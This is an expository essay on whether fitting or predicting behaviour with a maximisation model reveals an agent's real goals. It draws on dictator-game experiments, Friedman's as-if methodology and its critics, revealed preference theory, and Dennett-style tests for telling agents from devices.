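# Inferring Goals from Behaviour: What a Good Fit Confirms, and What Added Objectives Explain

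## What it means for a model of goals to fit behaviour

Economists and political scientists usually infer an agent's goals from its behaviour with a maximisation model, which derives behaviour by assuming that the agent picks the available option that scores highest on some objective. The objective, which economists call a utility function, is the rule for scoring the options. It might be profit for a firm or the chance of winning office for a candidate. If the agent does what the model implies, researchers say that the model fits, and many conclude that the agent really wants what the objective measures. Researchers have long disputed both this inference and the common practice of repairing a model that fails by adding another goal to the objective.

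### A gift of £4

An experimenter hands a person £10 and tells her she may pass any whole number of pounds to a stranger. The two will never meet or learn each other's names, and the stranger has no say. She passes £4 and keeps £6.

Economists call this set-up the dictator game. *Social Preferences*, a research review by Fehr and Charness (2024), puts the average gift at around 20 per cent of the money, so £4 is generous but not odd.

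A constraint is a limit on what the agent can do. Here the gift must be between £0 and £10, and every pound she passes comes out of her own money, so the two sums always add up to £10. Constraints matter to the inference as much as objectives do. If the rules had set a minimum gift of £4, a person who cared only about her own money would have passed £4 too, so the gift would not have been evidence of generosity.

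The rules set no minimum gift. The simplest objective is pure self-interest, which scores each option by the money she keeps. Keeping all £10 scores highest, so the model wrongly predicts a gift of zero. Hope of something in return can't explain her gift, because she plays once and anonymously. Fehr and Charness explain that researchers favour such games because they rule out repayment and reputation as motives. The small sums don't explain it either, because people have given up money to benefit or punish others in similar games with stakes of up to $10,000.

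### Four objectives that fit

Suppose instead that she cares about the stranger. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, described gifts like hers with a standard family of formulas from consumer theory. One simple member of that family is

U = (own money)^(1−a) × (stranger's money)^a

where U is the score and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the stranger. At *a* = 0 the formula collapses into self-interest. If she passes *g* pounds, the score is (10−g)^(1−a) × g^a. Taking logarithms leaves the best gift where it was and turns the score into (1−a) ln(10−g) + a ln g. At the best gift, the gain from passing a little more just balances the loss, so a/g = (1−a)/(10−g), which gives g = 10a. A gift of £4 therefore calls for *a* = 0.4.

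The weight *a* is a free parameter, a number that theory leaves open and the researcher chooses to fit the data. The idea of caring about strangers does not imply 0.4, and if she had passed £2, the researcher would have set *a* to 0.2. One gift does not determine the weight exactly, because she can pass only whole pounds and any weight from about 0.35 to 0.45 makes £4 her best choice.

Other objectives fit the behaviour as well as self-interest does. The table scores each gift under self-interest and four alternatives, each with its free parameter already tuned. The columns use different units, so only the highest score within each column matters.

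| Gift | Own money only | Concern for the stranger | Dislike of inequality | Wish to look fair | Obedience to a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10 | 0 | −2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| £1 | 9 | 3.74 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| £2 | 8 | 4.59 | 3.5 | 13.66 | 3 |
| £3 | 7 | 4.99 | 5 | 13.93 | 2 |
| £4 | 6 | 5.10 | 5.5 | 14 | 6 |
| £5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 13.94 | 5 |
| £6 | 4 | 4.70 | 3.5 | 13.80 | 4 |

For dislike of inequality, the score is her own money minus one eighth of the squared gap between the two payoffs. The squaring was itself chosen to fit the £4 gift. If the penalty were proportional to the gap, she would give nothing when the weight on inequality was below one half and £5 when it was above, because each pound she passes costs her £1 and closes the gap by £2. £4 would be a best choice only at a weight of exactly one half, where she would be indifferent among all gifts from £0 to £5.

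The squared version has the opposite problem. If she could divide the money as finely as she liked, she would never give exactly half, because near an equal split, keeping slightly more adds almost nothing to the penalty for inequality. Yet Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, note that typically 20 to 30 per cent of people in this game do give exactly half. They argue that a taste for fairness can match that pattern only with "awkward assumptions", such as a convenient kink in the objective.

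Their own remedy was to add a wish for others to perceive one as fair. Write *x* for the share she gives away and *m* for her image in the eyes of an audience. Their objective is

U = F(1−x, m) + t × G(x−½)

The first term rises with the money she keeps and with her image. The second is greatest at an equal split, and *t* is the weight she puts on fairness. The audience cannot see *t* and has to guess it from the gift, so her image depends on what people with other values of *t* would have given. In the solution that Andreoni and Bernheim favour, many people give exactly half and nobody gives slightly less. A gift of 40 per cent fits only if it is below the range that nobody gives. The table uses a much cruder version, in which other people's good opinion is worth four times the square root of the gift to her, and this is added to the money she keeps.

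Last, she may be doing what people generally think one should do. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, score an action as

u = V(money) + γ × N(action)

V is the value of the money kept. N runs from −1 to 1 and measures how appropriate people jointly consider the action, and γ is how much the individual cares about these judgements. To measure N, they asked 107 people who did not play the game themselves to rate every possible gift out of $10, and paid them for matching the most common rating. The smallest gift that most of them called appropriate was $4. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the ratings with an online sample chosen to represent the United States, and the smallest gift rated appropriate on average was again $4.

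The norm seems to explain her £4 naturally, since she keeps as much as she decently can. This works if the norm is a flat penalty of £5 on any gift below £4, as in the table, but graded ratings explain the choice less easily. Krupka and Weber's raters gave an average of −0.80 to passing nothing, 0.14 to passing $4 and 0.87 to passing $5. If she values money dollar for dollar, $4 beats $5 only when γ is below about 1.4, and it beats $0 only when γ is above about 4.3, so no value of γ makes $4 the best choice. A researcher who wanted to keep the norm could still make it fit by assuming that extra money becomes worth almost nothing to her just past $6.

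### Fit, prediction and retrofitting

Fit is how closely a model matches the data used to build it or set its parameters. All four rival models fit the gift perfectly, which is easy because each has a free parameter and only one gift to match.

Out-of-sample prediction is a stricter test, in which the researcher fixes the parameters and compares the model with data that were not used to choose them. Models that fit the first gift equally well can make different predictions about a second. If the same person is given £20 and *a* stays at 0.4, concern for the stranger predicts a gift of £8. Dislike of inequality predicts £9, because under that formula she always leaves a gap of £2. The wish to look fair predicts £4 again. The norm also predicts £4 if people judge gifts by the sum. If they judge by the share, the smallest decent gift rises to £8, and with the penalty still at £5 she does better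 to give nothing and keep the £20.

A wrong prediction, though, would count against the formula before it counted against the motive, because a different formula for the same motive could predict a different amount. If the audience's opinion of her depends on the share she gives away rather than the sum, the wish to look fair would also lead her to give £4 out of £10, but only £2 out of £20.

Published work does not always distinguish fit from prediction. Huffman and colleagues used the choices of 106 students in Krupka and Weber's experiment to estimate how heavily the students weighed money and norms, then compared the resulting predictions with those same choices. They call this a prediction exercise. The norm ratings did come from other people, but the two weights came from the choices the model had to match, so that part is fit.

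A model can predict one kind of new data well and another badly. Andreoni and Miller estimated their formulas on 176 students and then applied them to experiments with other participants. In an earlier study of their own, pairs of players chose between cooperating and exploiting each other. The formulas implied a cooperation rate between 6 and 22 per cent, and the actual rate averaged 20 per cent. The prediction held, but such a wide range makes this a weak test. Andreoni and Miller left out two well-known dictator experiments with stricter anonymity, arguing that the stricter procedure changes the situation. Gifts in those experiments averaged 9 and 15 per cent, compared with 23 per cent among their own students. The economist Breitmoser reports that later research found no formula of this kind compatible with giving in extended versions of the dictator game.

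Retrofitting is adding or changing an objective after seeing behaviour that the model failed to predict. Every rival in the table is a retrofit, because self-interest had already failed and the £4 was known before anyone chose a formula. The practice is common. Krupka and Weber complain that norms usually enter economics as "post-hoc interpretations" of behaviour that is otherwise hard to explain, and they collected their ratings separately from behaviour to avoid this criticism. Andreoni and Bernheim also began from patterns they already knew, but they then drew new predictions from their amended objective and ran new experiments to test them. Where an added objective comes from, and what else researchers can check it against, may matter more than the fact that it was added.

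### Three claims about one gift

A researcher who writes down *a* = 0.4 and sees the person give £8 out of £20 could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different support.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts the behaviour, and a record of successful predictions is enough to support it. A rule with no objective, such as "she gives away 40 per cent of whatever she has", would have predicted £8 just as well.

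A different claim is that her behaviour can be represented as maximising an objective, meaning that some scoring rule makes each of her choices the best one open to her. This is trivially true for a single gift, because the rule can score £4 as 1 and every other gift as 0. It can be false over several choices. Suppose that after passing £4 out of £10, she plays another round in which she has £8 to divide and the experimenter doubles whatever she passes. She passes £1, so she ends with £7 and the stranger with £2. She could have passed £2, which would have left £6 for her and £4 for the stranger, the same outcome she chose in the first round. But in the first round she turned down £7 for herself and £3 for the stranger, which is better for the stranger than the outcome she has now accepted and no worse for her. No objective that counts more money for either person as an improvement can produce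 both choices.

Andreoni and Miller ran a test of this kind. Each student divided tokens in eight or eleven problems, and the worth of a token to each side varied between problems. Of the 176 students, 18 made at least one inconsistent choice, and only 3 were inconsistent by more than a small margin. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent were inconsistent over eight problems and 95 per cent over eleven, so the students' results are evidence of order in their giving. They support the conclusion, in Andreoni and Miller's words, that a well-behaved utility function "could have generated their choices".

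The strongest claim is that the objective is her motive, the goal that actually moves her, if there is a fact about this beyond the behaviour. Twenty-five of Andreoni and Miller's students always divided the tokens so that both people earned the same amount. A formula that scores each outcome by the smaller of the two payoffs represents every choice they made. But it would equally represent the choices of a student who hates inequality, one who worries about what the experimenter will think, and one who learned as a child to split things evenly.

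Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the next. The model can fail even when a person has the motive, since she may care a good deal about the stranger but misunderstand the rules and give an amount that the formula did not predict.

### Two questions

The first question is whether a model's fit to behaviour, or even its successful prediction of behaviour, establishes its claim about motive. The second question arises when someone gives a gift the model didn't predict, and a researcher responds by adding a concern for strangers or for norms to the model's objective. Does the addition explain the gift, or does it only redescribe the gift as something the giver wanted?

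On one view, successful prediction is enough, because a model need only show that people behave as if they maximised something. On another, a goal is just a pattern in behaviour, so an agent whose behaviour fits the pattern well enough has the goal, and there is no further fact to find. On a third, motives are causes of behaviour, and two people who both give £4 may have different motives. Experimenters can sometimes reveal the difference by changing who is watching or how much it costs to give. There is also disagreement about added objectives, such as a duty to vote. Some hold that adding such a term makes the model fit again only by naming the behaviour it failed to predict. Others accept the term as an explanation if it also accounts for behaviour that was not used to choose it.

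## The view that successful prediction is enough

Someone who thinks successful prediction is enough can accept every doubt about why the person gave £4. She may have put no weight on the stranger's money and given out of habit, but on this view the formula is good enough if it predicts her next gift. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, defines it as the thesis that science has only practical goals and that theories are tools for reaching them. Scientific realists want theories to be true as well as useful.

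Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) is the best-known defence of instrumentalism in economics. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, instead calls Friedman's method causal realism.

### People who insure and gamble

Friedman had already used the central idea in a 1948 paper with the statistician Leonard Savage, which Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, examines. Their subject was expected utility, a maximisation model for choices with uncertain outcomes. If an option leads to wealth x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its score is

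V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is a curve that gives the utility of each level of wealth.

Suppose a woman has £100,000 and a one-in-ten chance of a fire that would cost her £64,000, and her utility is the square root of her wealth in thousands of pounds. Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, the same as if she had £92,160 for certain. She would therefore pay up to £7,840 for full insurance, although her average loss from the risk is only £6,400. The square-root curve gets flatter as wealth grows, and anyone whose curve flattens throughout will also refuse every fair bet. Yet some people who insure their houses also gamble. Friedman and Savage proposed a curve that flattens over some ranges of wealth and steepens over others, which allows the same person to buy insurance and gamble.

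They chose this shape to match five broad facts about risk-taking that they already knew, so the match was a fit rather than an out-of-sample prediction. They presented it as only a crude test.

They also expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied that they were claiming only that people behave as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities. In their view, the model should be judged only by whether it gave accurate enough predictions about the decisions it was meant to cover, not by what people say about their own reasoning or what psychologists discover about it. Economists now call a model offered on these terms an as-if model.

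### Billiards, leaves and falling bodies

Five years later Friedman turned this reply into a general rule that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is how well it predicts the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. The predictions can also concern past events, provided the researcher did not know about those events when making them.

One of Friedman's examples, which he and Savage had used before, is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls, measures the angles by eye and solves the equations in an instant. Nobody believes the player does this, but the observer trusts the hypothesis because a player whose shots were not close to the calculated ones would not be an expert.

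The leaves on a tree are a harder case, because they have no mind. Friedman supposes that each leaf positions itself as if it sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours are. This correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. A botanist would instead say that leaves grow better where there is more sun. Friedman also prefers this explanation, because it belongs to a theory that covers more phenomena and has survived more chances of being wrong, not because it is more realistic. He treats the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight as a compact substitute for a long list of rules about where leaves will be dense.

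Friedman uses an example from physics to argue that nobody can test a theory by checking its assumptions. In a vacuum, a body falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. The formula also works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but very badly for a feather. Both fall through air at a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, so measuring the pressure would not show whether it is close enough to zero for the formula to work. Physicists have to drop objects to find out. How much error is tolerable depends on how accurate the rival theories are and how much more effort they take to use. He therefore treats a description of when the formula works as part of the hypothesis, and expects scientists to revise that description as they gain experience.

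The phrase "as if" can cover different claims about the mind. Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, points out that a speaker may ascribe a goal falsely in order to describe behaviour correctly, as with the leaves. An economist who writes that people behave as if they cared only about themselves may believe that people have other motives, but that these make little difference to the problem at hand, or may want to avoid taking a position on what goes on in people's heads. In all three cases, the speaker is not asserting that the agent really has the goal.

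### Competition in place of intention

Practice explains why an expert's shots come close to the calculated ones. Economists need a similar reason to expect firms to behave as if they maximised profit, since no manager knows enough to do so. Alchian (1950) had suggested one in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them chose wisely. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, even if no traveller changes route.

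Alchian argued that markets select firms in the same way. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were trying to do. An economist can then predict how the population of firms will change without predicting what any one firm will decide. Friedman used the same reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. A firm may set its prices by habit or chance, but it will prosper and expand if they happen to maximise its returns, and will tend to lose resources if they don't.

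The argument supports less than Friedman needed, though it is appealing because it replaces a doubtful claim about managers' minds with a plausible one about bankruptcy. Alchian stressed that survival takes positive profits, not maximum profits, and complained that people confused the two. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. He allowed that repeated trials could push the survivors towards the best possible position if conditions stayed the same long enough. He also warned against reading skill into survival. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping once its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders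 of maximisation now claim Alchian's paper as their own. This may be because his paper leaves so much open.

Friedman's defence allows the claims about businessmen's aims and calculations to be false, so long as prices and quantities end up where profit is highest. In a reply reprinted in *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman 2007), the economist Herbert Simon objected that nobody had ever observed this, because an outside tester is no better able than the firm to work out where the maximum lies. For the same reason, nobody can check directly that the firms that maximise profit are the ones that survive.

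An instrumentalist can reply that economists don't need to check where the maximum is, because they can observe other consequences of the model, such as whether a price rises after a tax. Friedman based most of his confidence in the hypothesis on countless applications of this kind, which had repeatedly failed to contradict it. But he admitted that this record was "extremely hard to document", which is awkward for someone who wants to judge theories by their record alone.

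Selection also explains little outside markets. Giving a stranger £4 does not bankrupt anyone, so if a formula for giving predicts well, something other than competition must explain why.

### What businessmen said about their prices

In the textbook model, a firm expands output until the revenue from one more unit equals the cost of making it. In 1939 the Oxford economists R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the results of asking businessmen how they set prices. The businessmen said they simply worked out the average cost of a unit and added a margin for profit.

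Friedman listed this study in a footnote among the evidence critics brought against profit maximisation, but it did not persuade him. He thought testing economic theories by asking such questions was about as good as testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long. A billiard player might say that he "just figures it out", and a businessman that he prices at average cost, but neither answer would test the hypothesis about what they do. Friedman did think surveys could suggest new hypotheses when predictions failed.

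A better argument for his position than the joke about old age is that a mark-up rule and profit maximisation can lead to the same price. Suppose a firm can make any number of units at £10 each, and its sales are inversely proportional to the cube of its price. Its profit at price p is then proportional to (p − 10)/p³, which is highest at p = £15. A manager who always adds 50 per cent to cost will charge £15 even without knowing what marginal revenue is. If the cost rises to £12, the best price and the manager's price both rise to £18. Competition could have favoured firms with a 50 per cent mark-up over firms with other mark-ups, and the manager could have inherited the rule from a predecessor. In that case, Hall and Hitch's businessmen described their methods truthfully, and the maximisation model still predicted their prices.

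The two accounts give different predictions when demand changes. If customers become less sensitive to price, so that sales are inversely proportional to the square of the price, the most profitable price at a cost of £10 is £20. A manager who sticks to the old margin still charges £15. Friedman wanted this sort of evidence from the critics and said they rarely supplied it. He made an exception for the economist Richard Lester, who had cited changes in employment after changes in minimum wages. He accused another critic, R. A. Gordon, of protecting the mark-up theory from any test. Gordon had described an "irresistible tendency" to price at average cost, but then allowed firms to go below it to meet competition and above it when demand was strong. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict the theory if both exceptions were allowed.

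### Why look under the hood?

Hausman thinks that Friedman's rule persuades economists because it seems to follow from a reasonable premise, that a good theory is one that predicts well in its intended field. If that is so, it seems that the only way to judge a theory is to see how well it predicts there, and that the truth of its assumptions can't matter.

Hausman's essay *Why Look Under the Hood?* compares judging a theory only by its predictions to buying a used car after only a test drive. Even if a buyer only wants a car that drives safely, economically and comfortably, what a mechanic finds in the engine still matters, because the drive is a small sample of how the car will perform. Opening the hood would be pointless only if the buyer could observe all of the car's future performance. Economists can't observe all of a theory's future performance either, and they want theories mainly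 for situations in which they don't yet know what will happen. Hausman concludes that they should look at a theory's assumptions, especially when they apply it to new circumstances or repair it after a failure.

In the pricing example, maximisation and the 50 per cent rule predict prices equally well as long as only costs change. Their past success therefore doesn't help an economist predict the price after demand first changes, but an interviewer who has learned that the manager never alters the margin has a reason to expect £15.

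The best reply is also in Friedman's essay. Every theory leaves out almost everything, so a critic needs some way of telling which omissions matter. Ignoring a businessman's costs is worse than ignoring the colour of his eyes only because costs make more difference to what he does, and economists know that from comparing predictions that include costs with predictions that don't. A mechanic knows which worn parts are dangerous only because cars with such parts have broken down before. Inspection therefore depends on prediction and cannot replace it. Hausman concedes that a long record makes inspection less important, and that some faults are harmless, like a broken air conditioner in Alaska.

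The reply succeeds against anyone who treats realism as a virtue in itself. It does not save the rule that only predictions in a theory's intended field count, because the knowledge that makes inspection useful usually comes from other fields. In one of Friedman's own examples, he expected economists to predict correctly how a cigarette tax would affect retail prices if they treated cigarette makers as perfect competitors, that is, as firms too small to influence the price. The same model would have failed during the Second World War. Costs rose while the government held prices down, so perfect competitors would have cut production, but the cigarette makers increased it substantially. Friedman wrote that economists would "doubtless" have recognised this problem in advance. He explained that the firms increased production because each wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its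 brand. Anyone who foresaw the failure on those grounds would have been inspecting the model's assumptions.

The problem is more serious when someone wants to change behaviour and not just forecast it. Hausman's example is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment. For a time economists could use inflation to predict unemployment, but the relation broke down when governments tried to exploit it. Friedman himself had warned of this in 1967, arguing that people would come to expect the inflation and act accordingly. The relation's record had shown no sign of trouble up to then, so his warning came from thinking about why the relation held.

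### Axioms that people find appealing

Friedman and Savage faced a related difficulty when they returned to expected utility in 1952. They had little direct evidence of how well it predicted choices, so they looked for indirect evidence in its axioms, the simple principles of consistent choice from which it follows. Under the most disputed axiom, independence, any part that two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. They argued that readers would not deliberately violate the axioms, and that this was some reason to think people mostly obey them.

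Starmer objects that Friedman and Savage's argument is missing a step, because someone can accept a principle and still not act on it. A theory of the mind in which people's principles govern their choices could fill the gap, but it would be a large departure from the as-if method, which was supposed to make theories of the mind unnecessary. Starmer's complaint is that Friedman and Savage left the gap open and had ruled out the most obvious way to fill it, not that they secretly held such a theory.

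Savage's own choices show this gap. The economist Maurice Allais had devised two pairs of options. The first pair is a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people prefer the certain sum in the first pair and the larger prize in the second. Under expected utility, both choices depend on whether 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), so no curve u can produce this combination. Savage made the same two choices when he first met the problem. He later decided that the second was a mistake, and kept the axiom.

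Competition might fill the gap instead, if people learned from markets to be consistent or lost out when they were not. Starmer thinks this would suit Friedman's method much better, and he finds some evidence for it. For example, people usually demand more to give up an item than they would pay to get it, but the difference shrinks in some repeated auctions. However, he finds little direct evidence that markets bring people's choices closer to expected utility theory in particular.

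### A defence that keeps explanation

In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2024) defends as-if modelling while giving up part of Friedman's position. Behavioural economists amend standard models to match experiments, and many say they have replaced as-if models with process models, which describe how people really decide. Moscati replies that the mechanisms in the newer models are also too demanding for real people to carry out, and that as-if modelling is nothing to be ashamed of.

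Moscati's position, which he calls "as-if mentalism", is a form of antirealism. It holds that a theorist can use utilities and preferences without believing that they exist in anyone's head. Friedman could say much the same, but he valued the mechanism only as a compact way of generating predictions. Moscati thinks that decision theorists also want explanations, and that a good account of their work must allow for explanations by mechanisms. His claim covers only current decision theory and might not hold for other parts of economics or for later theories, whereas Friedman meant his rule for every science.

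In the insurance example, the mechanism is the flattening curve. It explains why the woman will pay more than the average loss, and it implies that she would pay less extra if the curve were straighter. A bare forecast that she will buy the policy does neither. It is less clear whether the curve explains *her* purchase. Lehtinen holds that as-if claims never explain why anyone behaves as they do, because they don't give the real causes. If nothing in the woman corresponds to the curve, then it explains how a choice like hers could come about, but she may have bought the policy because her mother's house burned down. Hausman's objection applies here too, since someone who regards the mechanism as fictional has little guidance about when its predictions will fail.

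### Predicting prices and proving a conspiracy

None of these defences requires inferring a motive from behaviour. Friedman says that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many others do too, and that the choice among them is partly arbitrary. He recommends choosing by simplicity and by how much a hypothesis predicts, but neither criterion indicates what an agent wants. Instrumentalists also do not have to define preferences in terms of choices, as some economists do in revealed preference theory.

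Friedman gives an example in which intentions do matter. In some industries, every seller calculates delivery charges from the same agreed location, wherever the goods come from. Economists can predict when this practice will appear by assuming that firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly power. But Friedman says that success in predicting the prices does not establish that the same assumption will help a prosecutor show that the firms conspired. For that, he says, the relevant evidence would be letters and memorandums.

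A researcher whose formula correctly predicts the giver's second gift is in the economist's position. The success is a reason to use the formula again for similar gifts. The instrumentalist does not claim to know whether the giver cares about the stranger.

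## The view that a goal is a pattern in behaviour

On another view, to have a goal is just to behave in ways that the goal predicts well. The behaviour of the woman who passed £4 can therefore settle whether she cares about the stranger. Once we have a full description of what she does and what she would do in other circumstances, no further fact about her goals remains.

This view is bolder than Friedman's. He could use a formula while regarding the goal in it as a fiction, like the leaves' search for sunlight. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, though, a formula that captures the pattern well enough is true. Some economists hold this view only about what they call preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied it to goals and beliefs in general.

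### Preferences as choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which most of his colleagues thought was impossible to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that he wanted to use choices alone to derive what economists knew about consumer demand. His main condition was that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another should not buy the second when she can afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition, which also rules out inconsistency over longer chains of choices, yields everything that economists had derived from preferences. Any shopper who meets this condition behaves as if she maximised some utility function, and Sydney Afriat later showed how to construct one from a finite list of purchases.

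These theorems leave open what a preference is. An economist could treat choices as evidence of something in the shopper's mind, but many say that to prefer coffee to tea is simply to choose coffee, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available. Beck calls this a narrow behaviourism because it concerns only the technical use of "preference" in economics. An economist who accepts it can still mean something about her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine.

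*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) uses this approach to argue against neuroeconomics, which brings measurements of the brain into theories of choice. According to a review on Econlib (2006), the best parts of the essay rest on the sensible observation that two fields which study totally different things cannot contradict each other. If preferences are only choices, a brain scan cannot show that an economist has described them wrongly, just as a study of cats cannot refute a theorem about prime numbers. The argument is sound to the extent that economics is about choices alone. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes that premise, arguing that standard theory has content which no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already use evidence other than choices.

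Another reason to define preferences by choices is that people choose in many ways. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that some choices come from habit or impulse, and others from a sense of obligation or careful calculation. Economists have also applied the same models successfully to rats and pigeons. Thoma thinks that if a model fits the choices well, it makes sense to leave out what caused them, because the model then covers every consistent chooser, whatever their psychology.

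Thoma's defence of revealed preference removes motives from the technical meaning of "preference", but she still treats them as states of mind. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent both choices with one consistent preference, an economist has to treat coffee before a meeting and coffee on a free day as different options. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to options described in such detail. She treats the detailed preferences as a summary of the woman's choices, which can help someone infer her simpler desires to enjoy the taste of coffee and to stay calm.

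Even the narrow version needs some psychology. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An economist who ignored his mistake would infer that he likes wasabi and predict his next meal badly. Thoma therefore accepts what she calls a limited mentalism about options (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). The economist must describe Sam's options consistently with Sam's beliefs about them, and include any feature Sam perceives that would change his choice.

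Beck objects that the features that would change someone's choice are exactly the ones that person cares about, so Thoma has brought motives back under another name. This seems too strong, because an economist can learn that meetings affect the woman's choice by recording what she drinks on days with and without them, and need not know why they matter. Thoma's concession still weakens the view, though, because Sam's choice does not show what he thought was on the spoon, so a full description of his behaviour has to include some of his beliefs.

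Critics also complain that if preferring is choosing, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) that this complaint relies on the wrong account of explanation, and that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one description. Dennett used a related idea as a test of whether a pattern is real.

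### Dennett's test

Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and goals. He did not require anything else inside it for this to be true.

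Orseau, McGill and Legg discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices* (2018). Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A Go-playing neural network is at the opposite extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

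In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered the suspicion that goals, on this account, are only convenient fictions. He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The description can have exceptions, as long as it is still shorter with the exceptions added.

The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment who always equalised the payoffs illustrate the idea. The number of tokens they had to pass to do this varied from problem to problem, so a full record of one student's choices is a list of eight or eleven numbers. "She makes both people earn the same" replaces that list and also predicts her choices in new problems. If she had departed from it once, the description plus that exception would still be a good summary.

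Dennett accepted that, on this view, two descriptions of a person's beliefs and desires might fit that person's behaviour equally well, each with its own exceptions. He thought there need then be no deeper fact about which was correct.

Compression alone cannot show that a pattern is a goal, since a parabola also describes the stone's path very briefly, and the stone has no goal. On Dennett's terms, a goal is real only if a description that mentions it does better than descriptions that don't, which requires a way to score them.

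### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues built one using Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. In their experiments a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. An observer begins by giving equal probability to two hypotheses:

- The triangle is a device. It reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of square and four possible last moves there are 24 situations, and a device may have any of four responses to each, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. The observer does not know the rule, and also allows for devices that respond partly at random.
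- The triangle is an agent. It wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually makes the best available move towards it, but errs at some unknown rate. The observer gives each balloon the same chance of being the goal, and averages over all the possible error rates.

After watching the moves, the observer calculates

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

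Suppose the triangle is moving right along a corridor towards the magenta balloon, with the other balloons behind it, and moves right 20 more times without arriving. If magenta is the goal, right is the only best move each time. Averaged over every error rate, the chance of 20 best moves in a row is 1/21, and the chance that magenta is the goal is 1/4, so P(moves | agent) is about 1/84. For a device, all 20 moves are responses to the same situation, with open floor ahead and a previous move to the right. Under Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices, the chance of the same response 20 times is 6/(21 × 22 × 23), or about 1/1,771. The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore about 21 to 1, so the observer should be about 95 per cent sure that it is.

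Both hypotheses can match the run perfectly. The agent hypothesis is better supported because it allowed for fewer other runs, and so gave this one a higher probability in advance. Its advantage would grow if the route had turns, since the device hypothesis requires another assumption about the response to each new situation, while the goal already implies what to do there.

Orseau and colleagues tested several paths. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. It was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a purely reactive device would hardly ever have found a balloon so difficult to reach. The device hypothesis was more probable when the triangle ran in circles or followed walls. An onlooker might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid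 walls, but the four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls.

The list of candidates matters even more in another case, where the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns away towards a second. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the odds favour the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. If they may occasionally change goals, the odds favour the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one. The second version's flexibility counts against it, because its probability is spread over many possible sequences of goals, but the observer still cannot determine from the path alone which version to use. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

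The comparison fails if the list of goals has no limit. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal in some imagined environment. The proof requires only an environment in which any departure from the behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A triangle that runs in circles then counts as a perfect agent that believes it must run in exactly those circles. McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues.

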